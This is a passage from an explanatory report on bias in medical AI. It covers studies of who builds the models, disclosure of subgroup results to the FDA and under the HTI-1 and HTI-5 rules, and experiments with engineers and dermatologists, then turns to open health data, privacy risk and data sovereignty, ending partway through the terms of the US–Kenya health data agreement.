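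These numbers are approximate. The US share of datasets was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. If both samples were random and the reviewers labelled them the same way, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The reviewers may have applied different standards. The US still came first and China second in both samples.

Nationality here means the country where an author works. Celi and colleagues' own team counts as entirely American by that measure, though its members come from six countries. A program inferred each author's sex from their first name, and such inferences are sometimes wrong. The search also covered only English-language papers from a single year, and many published studies never lead to a product.

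Even perfect counts of authors' backgrounds would not show that those backgrounds made the models biased. Celi and colleagues did not test the models, so their study cannot show whether those built by mostly male teams work worse for women. They say that researchers still need to establish how the gender imbalance among authors affects patients. The team and the data also tend to come from the same place. If a model built in Boston on Boston patients fails in Vietnam, the cause could be the patients, the developers' assumptions or both.

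### An experiment with 400 engineers

An experiment outside medicine comes closer to separating the effect of the team from the effect of the data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict people's maths ability from the kind of details found on a job application. Most were students on a university course, and 60 were freelancers. Each applied their model to 20,000 new people whose real scores were known from an international test of adult skills, making 8.2 million predictions in all.

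The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups:

- Biased data, from a sample selected in a way that worked against women.
- Representative data.
- The biased data, with a reminder that it might be biased.
- The biased data, with the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for a skewed sample.

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) also varied the rewards within each group. According to the experiment's registered plan, they set a higher pass mark for some students and offered some students more extra credit for accuracy.

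Biased training data was the main cause of biased predictions. But a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those who received better data worked longer and responded more to the rewards, because an extra hour of work achieves more with good data.

Women, engineers from minority groups and people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias did not write less biased code than the others. The evidence is stronger for women, who were 29% of the engineers. Only about 5%, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, and an effect in so small a group would be hard to detect.

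The makeup of a team mattered in a different way. Two men's models tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men. If each model's errors have a typical size s, and the correlation between the two models' errors is r, then

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + r)/2)

In an invented example where s is 10 points, the average has a typical error of 8.9 points if r is 0.6 and 7.7 points if r is 0.2. But as with the oximeter readings, averaging cannot remove an error that both models share.

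The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. The guide worked for engineers who understood it, but most of those who received it did not follow it. Overall, the group given the guide produced worse algorithms than the group given only the reminder.

When the task was fixed, better data reduced bias far more than changing who wrote the code would have. That supports the case for better datasets and counts against relying on diverse hiring alone. However, the researchers had already chosen the problem, the label and the people to test, and they had a representative dataset to hand out. Critics think a team's background matters most in those decisions, which the experiment did not examine. In the Spanish hearing study, for example, the data could improve only after someone realised that homemakers were missing.

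The engineers' trouble with the written guide suggests that proper training might help more. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined the advertised content of 36 US university programmes in health AI, some of which may teach more than they advertise. Twenty-nine included ethics, but only eight covered where health data come from or how this limits a model. Of 92 named instructors, 70 came from computing, data science or statistics, 15 from medicine and three from the social sciences or humanities. Only five programmes put students with clinical and technical backgrounds in the same teams or gave teams a clinical mentor.

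### Which results companies disclose

A hospital that buys a model depends on tests that other people chose to run. Giancotti and colleagues cite a model that came with the most widely used health record software in the US and was designed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

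The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for devices it authorises. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 of these summaries from 2021 to 2025 for *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, the latest review of them. They excluded 586 that contained nothing relevant to trustworthy AI. Of the remaining 519 summaries, 130 (25%) gave some evidence on fairness, usually results for different groups of patients. The share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

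The 25% figure overstates how common disclosure is. If the discarded summaries are also counted as having no evidence on fairness, the figure for all 1,105 is about 12%. Salih and colleagues also counted any relevant evidence, however thin, and manufacturers rarely reported a formal measure of fairness.

Summaries of AI medical devices report the demographics of test patients more often than they used to. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023, and only 4.5% of their summaries described the patients' demographics. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, and 43.5% of their summaries reported patients' sex, while 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. Some of the increase may reflect different ways of counting. Hospitals also need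 to know how well a device worked for each group, which demographics alone do not show.

A company may have run a test even if the result is missing, because the FDA also receives confidential documents. But published studies show the same pattern. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. The researchers reported how many patients belonged to each age, sex or racial group in 392 of these studies, but reported how well the product worked for any of those groups in only 83.

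Most of these researchers therefore had at least some of the information needed for a subgroup analysis but did not publish one. Some groups may have been too small for a reliable result, but the gap is too wide for missing records to be the main explanation. The problem also exists outside the US. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the 20 products from Japan that it examined.

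### The US disclosure rule that is about to end

Many predictive tools reach doctors inside health record software, and a separate US rule, HTI-1, has covered these tools. It was meant to let doctors judge whether an algorithm was fair and suitable for their patients. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

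Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include its training data, intended patients, known risks, performance and who paid for it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that the disclosures apply only to tools supplied as part of certified software.

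On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes these disclosures, often called AI model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists their removal among the main changes. ONC published the official text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October, and the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027.

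ONC kept this part of its original plan but dropped much of the rest. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, and the final rule removes 14. ONC says that lighter requirements will give developers more time for what doctors and hospitals need and increase competition. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

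That objection has some merit, because a busy doctor may never open a model card, and a description of the training data does not show how a tool performs on local patients. But ONC proposed removing the requirement before it was a year old, which left little time to demonstrate any benefit.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts when negotiating contracts, though a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain. Standards for documenting datasets exist but are voluntary. HTI-5 does not affect the FDA's summaries, so buyers can still consult them for tools the agency has authorised as medical devices.

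### When doctors use a fair model

Even fully disclosing a model's accuracy would not show what happens when doctors use it. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, part of a larger group of physicians from 39 countries. The doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases online and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw an AI model's suggestion and could change their answer. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, with roughly equal numbers for each skin type.

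Without help, dermatologists included the correct diagnosis among their three in 38% of cases, and primary care doctors in 19%. Both groups did about four percentage points worse on dark skin than on light skin. The model was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy on every skin type. The table shows how often a doctor's first choice was correct for the eight main diseases in the study.

| Doctors | Without AI | With AI | Gap between light and dark skin |
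|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | No significant change |
| Primary care doctors | 13% | 22% | Widened by 5 points |

Primary care doctors probably improved on dark skin too, but by less. If a third of the photographs showed dark skin, an overall gain of nine points and a gap that widened by five points imply gains of about 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark. Deciding whether to use such a model is difficult, because withholding it would keep the gap smaller but leave patients of every skin tone with worse diagnoses.

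Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompts doctors to consider other diseases, and that primary care doctors know less about which ones they can rule out on dark skin. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that, before seeing the AI's suggestion, primary care doctors who treated mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Doctors gave up a correct first choice for a wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time, so blind trust in the model is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

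The model was already about equally accurate across skin types, so adding more images of dark skin to the training data would not obviously help. Teaching doctors how diseases look on dark skin seems more promising, but the experiment tested neither approach.

The position of a button in the software also changed the results. Doctors could click the button to make the AI's suggestion their first choice, and Groh and colleagues moved it from the top of the list to the bottom for some of them. With the button at the bottom, the first choice was correct less often, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care doctors.

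The experiment used single photographs, with no medical history and no chance to examine the patient, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a clinic. The doctors also learned the correct answer after each case, which rarely happens so quickly in practice. To find out whether a model will widen a gap among its own patients, a hospital would have to test its doctors and the model together and compare the results for specialists and generalists.

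## What open health data has achieved

Sharing health data comes first among the remedies that Norori and colleagues propose, and some databases have now been open for long enough to judge the results. Advocates expect openness to reduce bias in four steps:

1. Hospitals and research programmes release data.
2. More people use the data, and they come from more varied backgrounds than the team that collected it.
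3. The new users notice faults that the original team missed.
4. Developers correct those faults, and their models improve for the groups they used to fail.

Charpignon, Celi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and inclusion*, argue for much of this chain. Their historical example is right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to take measurements. For years, researchers who reanalysed a 1996 dataset on the procedure mostly reached conflicting conclusions. Doctors got a clear answer only after several teams of statisticians had worked through the same records.

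The evidence is strong for the first step and gets thinner with each one after it.

### Release and reuse

Developers now have many open datasets to choose from. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) surveys more than 1,000 open collections of medical images. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required the researchers it funds to plan how they will share their data.

Image totals can still mislead. One group of three retinal datasets in the survey holds about 88,000 images, but 84,898 of them come from a single dataset. Khan and colleagues' inventory lists an eye dataset of exactly that size, collected from 37 people, so it is presumably the same one.

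Researchers use openly released health data both to develop AI models and to test commercial products. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024) reviewed models that combine several kinds of data, such as scans and genetic tests. Public portals supplied 61% of the data sources, another 15% were public in some other way, for example on a publisher's website, and 24% were private. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 87 of the 192 datasets in published tests of commercial eye-image software were publicly available.

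One drawback of heavy reuse is that researchers tend to study whatever the available data cover. In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) complain that much work relies on a few public datasets and returns to the same tasks, such as predicting deaths or length of hospital stay, while maternal mortality gets much less attention.

### Four ways of giving access

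"Open" covers very different arrangements. Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Open Health Data*, compare four large repositories:

- MIMIC contains intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers take a short online course and can then download the data free of charge. The files are small enough to analyse on a personal computer.
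- UK Biobank follows about 500,000 volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, and holds their genetic data, scans and later health records. Researchers apply with a specific project and get data if UK Biobank approves it.
- All of Us is an NIH programme that aims to enrol at least a million people who reflect the diversity of the US. Researchers analyse the data in an online workspace, under agreements that also place requirements on their institutions.
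- OpenSAFELY covers the family-doctor records of about 58 million patients in England. Researchers send in a program, which runs where the records are stored, and they receive only the results. Federated learning applies a similar idea to training a model.

Under the usual meaning of open data, OpenSAFELY is a borderline case, since outsiders never obtain the records.

Once a hospital lets people download its data, it cannot be sure of getting every copy back. An online workspace avoids this problem but needs a good internet connection, which many African hospitals lack, according to Yakubu, Anazodo and colleagues (2025) in *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa*.

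MIMIC has also cost far less than All of Us, with about $14.4 million in funding compared with about $2.16 billion. MIMIC reuses records a hospital had already made, while All of Us has to recruit participants, store their samples and sequence their genomes.

### The risk of identifying patients

Removing names does not make a record anonymous. Suppose an open database gives the age, sex and week of admission of 60,000 patients over ten years. With 70 possible ages, two sexes and 520 weeks, there are 72,800 combinations. If patients were spread across these at random, about 44% would have a combination no other patient shared. A neighbour who knew when a 52-year-old man went into hospital could probably find his record and read his diagnoses.

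Without the week of admission, only 140 combinations remain, and about 430 patients share each one. The people who prepare such databases therefore often shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This hides when the patient was in hospital but keeps the time between events.

Patients in small groups are easier to identify. If the same database records ethnicity, and one group has 600 patients, only about four of them share each combination of age and sex. The groups that most need better data therefore face the greatest risk from sharing it. Recording ethnicity makes it possible to check a model for bias, but it also adds to that risk.

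In practice, identification seems to be rare. Balagopalan and colleagues report no known case of a patient being identified in MIMIC since its first release in 1996, and they consider many privacy fears overblown. However, someone who identified a patient would have little reason to announce it. MIMIC is also little guide to the risks of genetic databases, because dates can be shifted to hide a patient's identity but DNA can't.

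In *Global healthcare fairness*, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) support sharing more data but accept that the risk of patients being identified "will never be zero". They want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, and suggest that holding back medical AI could do more harm than the possible identification of some patients.

### Who publishes with open data

The second step requires open data to attract different people. Charpignon and colleagues tested this on 5,219 papers about AI in intensive care, published between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 2,307 used MIMIC or eICU, a similar database covering many US hospitals, and the other 2,912 used only private data.

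Researchers from low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) appeared more often on papers that used open data. Of the open-data papers, 10.1% had at least one LMIC author, compared with 6.2% of the private-data papers. LMIC researchers made up 6.7% of individual authors on the open-data papers and 3.5% on the private-data papers. The study's summary describes the first pair of figures as shares of authors, but its detailed results show that they are shares of papers.

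However, the result depends on assumptions about missing information. Charpignon and colleagues left out 820 of the open-data papers (36%) because they did not know where all the authors worked, compared with 218 of the private-data papers (7%). If none of the omitted papers had an LMIC author, the shares would be 6.5% for open-data papers and 5.8% for private-data papers, and chance could explain the difference. If all the omitted papers had one, the open-data share would be 42%. The paper gives the 5.8% figure as 7.3%, but its significance test fits 5.8%.

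Charpignon and colleagues also say that their study does not show causation. A wealthy institution, for instance, can pay for its own data and computing, so its researchers need MIMIC less. Some journals may prefer studies of new private datasets and charge fees that researchers in poorer countries cannot afford.

Women made up 27.8% of authors on papers using open data and 30.8% on papers using private data. Among authors at US institutions, 8.6% of those using open data worked at colleges and universities officially classed as minority-serving, compared with 5.6% of those using private data.

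Gorijavolu and colleagues looked at a much larger set of papers, up to the end of 2025, and found far bigger differences between repositories.

| Repository | Papers citing it | Authors in LMICs | First authors in LMICs | Last authors in LMICs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 9,924 | 41.8% | 43.8% | 41.5% |
| UK Biobank | 11,803 | 22.9% | 29.4% | 26.7% |
| OpenSAFELY | 6,256 | 17.4% | 22.0% | 21.9% |
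| All of Us | 2,066 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% |

LMIC researchers made up about the same share of first and last authors on the MIMIC papers as of all authors, so they often led the work. Easy access may be one reason. MIMIC's organisers have also held datathons, events where doctors and programmers analyse data together, in more than 30 countries. All of Us focuses on the US, so researchers elsewhere might be less interested in it even if they could download all its data.

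Women, however, made up a smaller share of the authors citing MIMIC (31.8%) than of those citing All of Us (43.2%). Computer science, where women write a smaller share of papers, accounted for 43.3% of the papers citing MIMIC.

Much of this evidence comes from people close to MIMIC. Leo Anthony Celi co-wrote the papers introducing its two latest versions, both authorship studies, and the paper reporting no known identifications. The data and code for both authorship studies are public, so independent researchers can check the results.

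### Why the two MIMIC figures differ

The like-for-like figures for LMIC participation are 6.7% and 41.8%. Comparing 10.1% with 41.8% makes participation appear to have quadrupled, but this is misleading, partly because the first figure counts papers and the second counts authors.

One reason for the gap is that Gorijavolu and colleagues counted every paper that cites the publications introducing a repository. A paper can cite MIMIC as an example of open data without using its data. Charpignon and colleagues checked by hand that the papers in their open-data group were relevant MIMIC or eICU studies.

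The problem is worse for OpenSAFELY. Its figures are based on citations of a 2020 paper about risk factors for dying of COVID-19, which many researchers would have cited for its medical findings. The citing authors come from 148 countries, which shows how widely people read the paper but provides very little evidence of who can use the platform.

Charpignon and colleagues included only intensive care and stopped at 2022, while Gorijavolu and colleagues included every field and another three years.

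How China was counted may matter most. The World Bank classes China as an upper-middle-income country, which makes it an LMIC. Celi and colleagues found that 24% of authors on clinical AI papers in 2019 worked there, and China is a leading producer of research on AI in intensive care. It therefore seems unlikely that all LMICs together supplied only 3.5% to 6.7% of authors in this field. Charpignon and colleagues may have counted only poorer countries, although they describe the category more broadly.

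Among Charpignon and colleagues' open-data papers, 7.9% had a first author in an LMIC. For comparison, *Global disparities in scientific publications* covers 4,982 articles in ten intensive-care journals from 2018 to 2022. About 10.1% came from outside high-income countries, but only 1.1% came from countries poorer than the upper-middle-income group. The open-data share is therefore slightly below the normal level for intensive-care research if LMICs include upper-middle-income countries, and about seven times that level if they do not.

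The same question applies to the 41.8% figure. If most of those authors work in China, we cannot infer much from it about whether open data has helped researchers in Uganda or Bolivia.

### Learning from patients in Boston

Even researchers who use MIMIC may learn little that helps their local patients. Gorijavolu and colleagues stress that its records come from one academic hospital, whose patients mostly have insurance and live in a US city. They write that leading a study of those patients "does not automatically translate into locally relevant knowledge".

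Suppose a Ugandan researcher uses MIMIC to build a model that predicts sepsis deaths from hourly blood pressure readings and repeated blood tests. A ward that measures blood pressure twice a day and has to send blood samples to another town could not use the model as designed. Yet sepsis is most common and deadliest in sub-Saharan Africa and other poorer regions. Charpignon and colleagues note that more than 75% of the clinical studies behind the 2021 sepsis guidelines took place in high-income countries.

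MIMIC has become a standard test for new machine learning methods, and a computer scientist can publish a better score on it without having a particular hospital in mind. Many researchers who use it may therefore not be trying to build something for local use.

The work can still have value, because someone who has learned to clean and analyse hospital records with MIMIC can apply those skills to local records. Charpignon and colleagues count such training among the benefits of open data. Gorijavolu and colleagues think the more important question is whether such work leads to investment in open datasets from the researchers' own health systems, which their citation counts cannot show.

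### Faults that outsiders found

Open data has revealed most about bias at the third step, where outsiders look for faults. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) measured how often models trained on large public collections of chest X-rays reported "no finding" for patients who had a disease. The models made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The error could be even more frequent for patients in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

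Part of the difference may come from using the same threshold for groups with different disease rates, as in the later work of Yang, Liu and colleagues. Outsiders could investigate that too, because the images were public. Public X-rays also allowed Yang, Zhang and colleagues to test bias corrections and Compton and colleagues to run their pooling experiment. One team can measure a problem and others can then test explanations and remedies on the same patients' data, much as advocates of open data hope.

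These audits mostly tested models that researchers had built themselves. Open images are not enough to test a commercial product, because the company must also provide access to the software.

Auditors also need to know which group each patient belongs to. In the published tests of commercial eye-image software, only 21% of the datasets included patients' ethnicity, and about half included their age or sex.

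Researchers with access to the same open data may still be unable to reproduce a study if its computer scripts are not public. Anyone using an intensive-care database has to decide which patients to include, how to define a disease and how to handle missing values, and the scripts record these choices. *Public Availability of Data Management and Analysis Scripts* examined 910 articles based on four open intensive-care databases. About 93% did not provide their data-preparation scripts, and a similar share did not provide their analysis scripts.

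The COVID-19 pandemic showed how sharing data can spread its faults as well as reveal them. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review that found serious gaps in the documentation of more than 75% of the most reused COVID-19 datasets. According to Balagopalan and colleagues, researchers published several hundred models during the pandemic, but only a handful looked promising enough for clinical use. Some developers merged public datasets into what critics call "Frankenstein datasets", whose labels are hard to check.

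### What open collections still lack

In Latin America, most open health data describes populations, which makes it more useful for planning services than for training diagnostic models. Of the 141 papers Restrepo and colleagues reviewed, 125 used data in tables, such as counts of deaths or vaccinations, and only a handful used images. Restrepo and colleagues say they found no clinical dataset, although their list includes ultrasound scans from 55 pancreas cases in Colombia and brain scans of Mexicans with cocaine addiction. These collections are too small and specialised to train a general model for reading chest X-rays or eye images.

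Local data seems to attract local researchers. Of the 141 papers, 120 had at least one author who worked at a Latin American institution. Restrepo and colleagues think other countries lag behind Brazil, whose government database is heavily used, because they either lack the staff and systems to create datasets or have records that nobody prepares and publishes.

*Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025), a catalogue from Germany's development agency, GIZ, lists 180 datasets for AI. Only 28 cover healthcare, half as many as cover agriculture, and 21 datasets across all subjects consist of images. The compilers favoured open datasets, so the catalogue's high share of open licences does not show that African health data is generally open. They warn that users may need permission even for "open access" data, and that much useful data exists only on paper.

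MRI datasets from LMICs exist, but they are scarce and easy to miss. Some claims about missing data therefore go too far. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review that found no LMIC datasets among 110 collections of MRI scans, but Restrepo and colleagues' list, published the same year, includes MRI data from Mexico, an LMIC.

Age is another gap in the data. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes a growing age bias in medical AI. Adding data from more countries would not correct this bias if every new dataset also consisted mainly of adults.

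Yakubu and colleagues explain why African hospitals share so few images. Private clinics own most of the scanners, power cuts damage equipment, and many hospitals have no central system for storing scans. Few staff know how to prepare images for AI, and getting permission to share them can take a long time. Foreign researchers may also struggle to win the trust of local institutions.

Several projects are trying to fill these gaps. A Ugandan team spent more than a year collecting chest X-rays from people with suspected tuberculosis in urban and rural areas, because the lack of open African images was holding back local models (*PaliGemma-CXR*, 2025). The paper reports 1,835 images in total, but its figures for each site add up to 2,028. *PASSION for Dermatology* provides skin images with a basic model and separate results for different groups of patients, which later developers can compare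 with their own.

Yakubu and colleagues propose contests with prizes for the best African dataset instead of the best algorithm. Doctors would enter by sharing their images, and judges would reward accurate labels and a good mix of patients. Hospitals could then send the data to better-equipped institutions to train models, which raises questions about who owns the results and who profits. The contests are only a proposal, so it isn't yet clear whether prizes would be enough to pay for the work.

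### Whether patients have benefited

No published study appears to show that open data has reduced gaps in patient care. The two authorship studies counted researchers, and the X-ray audits measured model errors.

Some research comes close to testing the fourth step. For example, Daneshjou and colleagues closed the performance gap between skin colours in two existing models, but they did not follow any patients. Groh and colleagues' experiment with doctors suggests that even a model that works equally well for everyone may not lead to equal care.

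A direct test of whether open data reduces missed diagnoses could start with a model that an audit on open data had shown to be biased. Some hospitals would switch to a corrected version while others kept the old one, and researchers would compare missed diagnoses in each patient group at both sets of hospitals before and after the change. They would also need to know whether the open data had led to the correction, and companies seldom disclose this.

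The best-documented correction of a biased medical algorithm relied entirely on private data. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the cost algorithm using a hospital's records, and the manufacturer confirmed it with insurance data.

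## Who controls shared health data and who benefits

Open data can lead to better medical AI without helping the people it describes. A company might train a model on free X-rays from Uganda, for example, and sell it at a price that Ugandan hospitals cannot pay. Critics call this extraction, and their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can use open data free of charge.
2. Turning data into a medical product takes computing, skilled staff and capital.
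3. Most of these are in rich countries.
4. Companies in rich countries therefore capture most of the value, and the patients whose data they used have to buy the product or go without.

### How much of the objection is documented

Open data is free to use, but medical products are expensive to develop, and the resources for developing them are concentrated outside Africa. Francisca Mutapi, a professor of global health at the University of Edinburgh, writes in a 2026 article for Semafor that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. Data centres on other continents handle an estimated 70% to 90% of its cloud traffic. *The promise of data science for health research in Africa* (Adebamowo, Callier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the continent has 17% of the world's people and 25% of its disease, but 3% of its health workers and 2% of its health research output.

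The claim that value flows abroad is mostly an inference from these facts. Adebamowo and colleagues mention a dispute over the unauthorised use of African DNA samples to develop a genetic testing chip, but a few disputes cannot show how often this happens. To measure it, researchers would need to know whose data went into each product and how much the product earned, and companies rarely publish either.

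Data is not used up when it is shared, unlike the oil and minerals that critics often compare it to. A company in Boston can train a model on a copy while researchers in Kampala work with the original. But those researchers can lose the chance to publish first. They can also lose the power to ask for something in return, because anyone can already get the data for free.

### What the critics want

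In *Open data sharing and the Global South—Who benefits?* (*Science*, 2018), Serwadda, Ndebele and colleagues accepted that there are good ethical reasons to share data, but worried that researchers in poorer countries may collect data without having the means to make full use of it. They wanted training and community engagement to accompany sharing.

*Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Aruleba and colleagues, 2021) argues that this focus on missing skills and equipment can mislead. It draws on interviews with African data experts, retold as stories about fictional characters. The paper attributes people's hesitation to share data more to unequal power, a history of extraction, too little effort to build trust, and policies designed for Western countries than to missing skills and equipment. If this is right, buying computers for African universities would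 not be enough to make sharing fair. Interviews can reveal such problems but can't show how common they are.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles, which aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't require that the people in a dataset have a say over its use.

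Data sovereignty is the broader claim that a people or country should decide how others store, use and profit from data about it. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, whose authors include staff of the Indian Council of Medical Research, proposes giving this authority to the institutions closest to patients, which would control how data is collected, who gets access, how models are tested and how benefits are shared. Mutapi wants African countries to "domesticate" health AI by building the laws, data centres and skills to develop it themselves.

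These proposals would put different people in charge of the data. A hospital, an Indigenous community and a national government may disagree about the same records, and a government that wins control from foreign companies can still ignore its own citizens. In African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026), Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath asks whether a government has the right to give away data that people created.

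### Why others want more sharing

Seastedt and colleagues reply in a 2022 article that restricting data would hurt the populations that AI already serves badly. They argue that new barriers would especially harm developing countries, because fewer of their patients would be included in large databases and models would continue to favour patients in rich countries. However, they mainly argue against privacy restrictions, so they address the worry about exclusion better than the worry about profit.

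Alberto Lemma, a researcher at the think tank ODI Global, takes nearly the opposite view. He told African Business that African countries lose nothing by withholding data, because their position stays the same. Seastedt and colleagues see that unchanged position as the harm. But Lemma also thinks medical models should train on local data, as long as the exchange goes both ways.

The two sides are partly comparing different alternatives. Suppose a country takes 500,000 chest X-rays a year, and an accurate model would be worth $3 per X-ray to its health service. A foreign company can build the model only with the country's data and would charge $2 per X-ray.

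| The country's choice | Price per X-ray | Yearly gain to the health service |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the data | No accurate model | $0 |
| Share freely | $2 | $500,000 |
| Share in return for half price | $1 | $1,000,000 |

Sharing data freely is better than withholding it, as Seastedt and colleagues argue, but sharing on good terms is better still. A country that asks for half price risks losing the deal permanently. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile if the company is more likely than not to agree. If the company had no rivals, it could charge almost $3, and the country would gain almost nothing from sharing freely.

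Lemma would accept a trade in which African countries get access to AI tools and diagnostic systems, lower prices, local research partnerships and help building capacity. He thinks they should negotiate as a group, because a buyer can easily isolate the weakest country. Seastedt and colleagues would accept limits that keep the privacy risk at a level society has agreed on. A single agreement could satisfy both, but not if anyone can download the data without conditions.

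### Contracts, licences and local storage

#### Benefit-sharing clauses

A benefit-sharing clause is a promise in a contract to give the people or country that supplied the data something in return, such as money, cheaper products or training. The supplier usually has to enforce the clause by detecting breaches and paying for lawyers, which is hard for a small hospital dealing with a foreign company.

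Funders can make enforcement easier by attaching the terms to their grants. H3Africa, a $176 million genetics programme funded by the NIH and Wellcome, gave African researchers protected time to analyse and publish their data before it became public, according to Adebamowo and colleagues. Its policies also required African researchers to lead the studies and African institutions to be the main recipients of the grants. The protected time means that researchers elsewhere have to wait for the data, and the whole field may learn about some findings later.

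A buyer can also enforce terms by withholding payment. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* describes an award from England's National Health Service that pays its final instalment only if an algorithm meets accuracy and fairness targets on a national collection of chest images. The same approach could work in poorer countries if the buyer is large enough for companies to want its business.

#### Licences that depend on the user or the purpose

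Some licences let certain people use data freely but set extra conditions for others. In October 2024, India's medical imaging programme, MIDAS, released 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres under a licence that allows only non-commercial use. A company that wants to use the images in a product needs separate permission, which gives the owners a chance to negotiate. Users downloaded the collection 738 times within a month of it being added to the national AI repository.

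The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which African legal scholars developed, also treats users differently depending on where they are. Users in Africa and other developing countries get terms similar to those of an ordinary open licence, while users in rich countries have to share benefits with the community that provided the data. Because location is only a rough guide to wealth, a small charity in London could face stricter terms than a large company in Lagos.

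Data owners have to enforce these licences themselves, usually in court. That is difficult because they can seldom tell from a finished model which images its developers used. Copyright may also not cover plain facts, such as a list of blood pressure readings, so owners of such data may need users to sign a contract before downloading it.

For researchers, the main drawback is complexity. A team with members in Kampala and Boston may fall under two sets of terms. If a university group trains a model on data licensed for non-commercial use and later founds a company, it may have to renegotiate the licence or retrain the model without that data. Combining ten datasets can mean complying with ten licences, and some of their terms may conflict.

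#### Storage in the country of origin

A government can require health data to stay on servers within its borders. Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023 does this, with limited exceptions such as for patients who travel abroad for treatment (Munga and Mosero, 2026, *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*). Regulators and courts enforce such laws, so a hospital does not have to sue anyone itself.

Kenya has shown that it can enforce its data laws against a foreign company. Worldcoin, a project linked to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had collected biometric data from about 300,000 Kenyans. The authorities suspended the project in 2023, and in 2025 a court banned it from collecting more data and ordered it to delete the data it held.

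If health data must be stored in the country it comes from, foreign researchers may have to rent computing there or send their programs there, as OpenSAFELY's users do in England. Local researchers can also be worse off if the rules stop them from using a cheaper or faster service abroad. Storing data locally doesn't determine who decides how it is used. For example, a ministry could keep every record on a server in Nairobi and still let a foreign agency search them.

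### The health agreement between the US and Kenya

On 4 December 2025, Kenya and the US signed a health cooperation framework and a separate data sharing agreement. The US pledged $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its health spending by $850 million, as Mensah (2026) reports in *Kenya court declares $2.5bn US health deal unconstitutional*. This was the first deal under the Trump administration's "America First" global health strategy, which followed the closure of the US aid agency USAID. By the end of October 2026, the US had signed 36 such deals, 25 of them with African countries.

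The agreement would give only the US government access to Kenya's data, so the data would not be open. But many of the same arguments about control apply, because a rich country was asking for a poorer country's health data with a great deal of money at stake.

#### What the governments agreed

Kenya would supply totals from its reporting systems for seven years, and the US would spend $175 million on Kenya's data systems, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, list the main safeguards:

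- Kenya would not provide data about identifiable people "to the maximum extent practical".
- The US would use the data only for purposes covered by the agreement, and would protect its confidentiality.
- Kenya would keep sole ownership of the data and the intellectual property.
- Kenyan law would prevail if the two sides disagreed.

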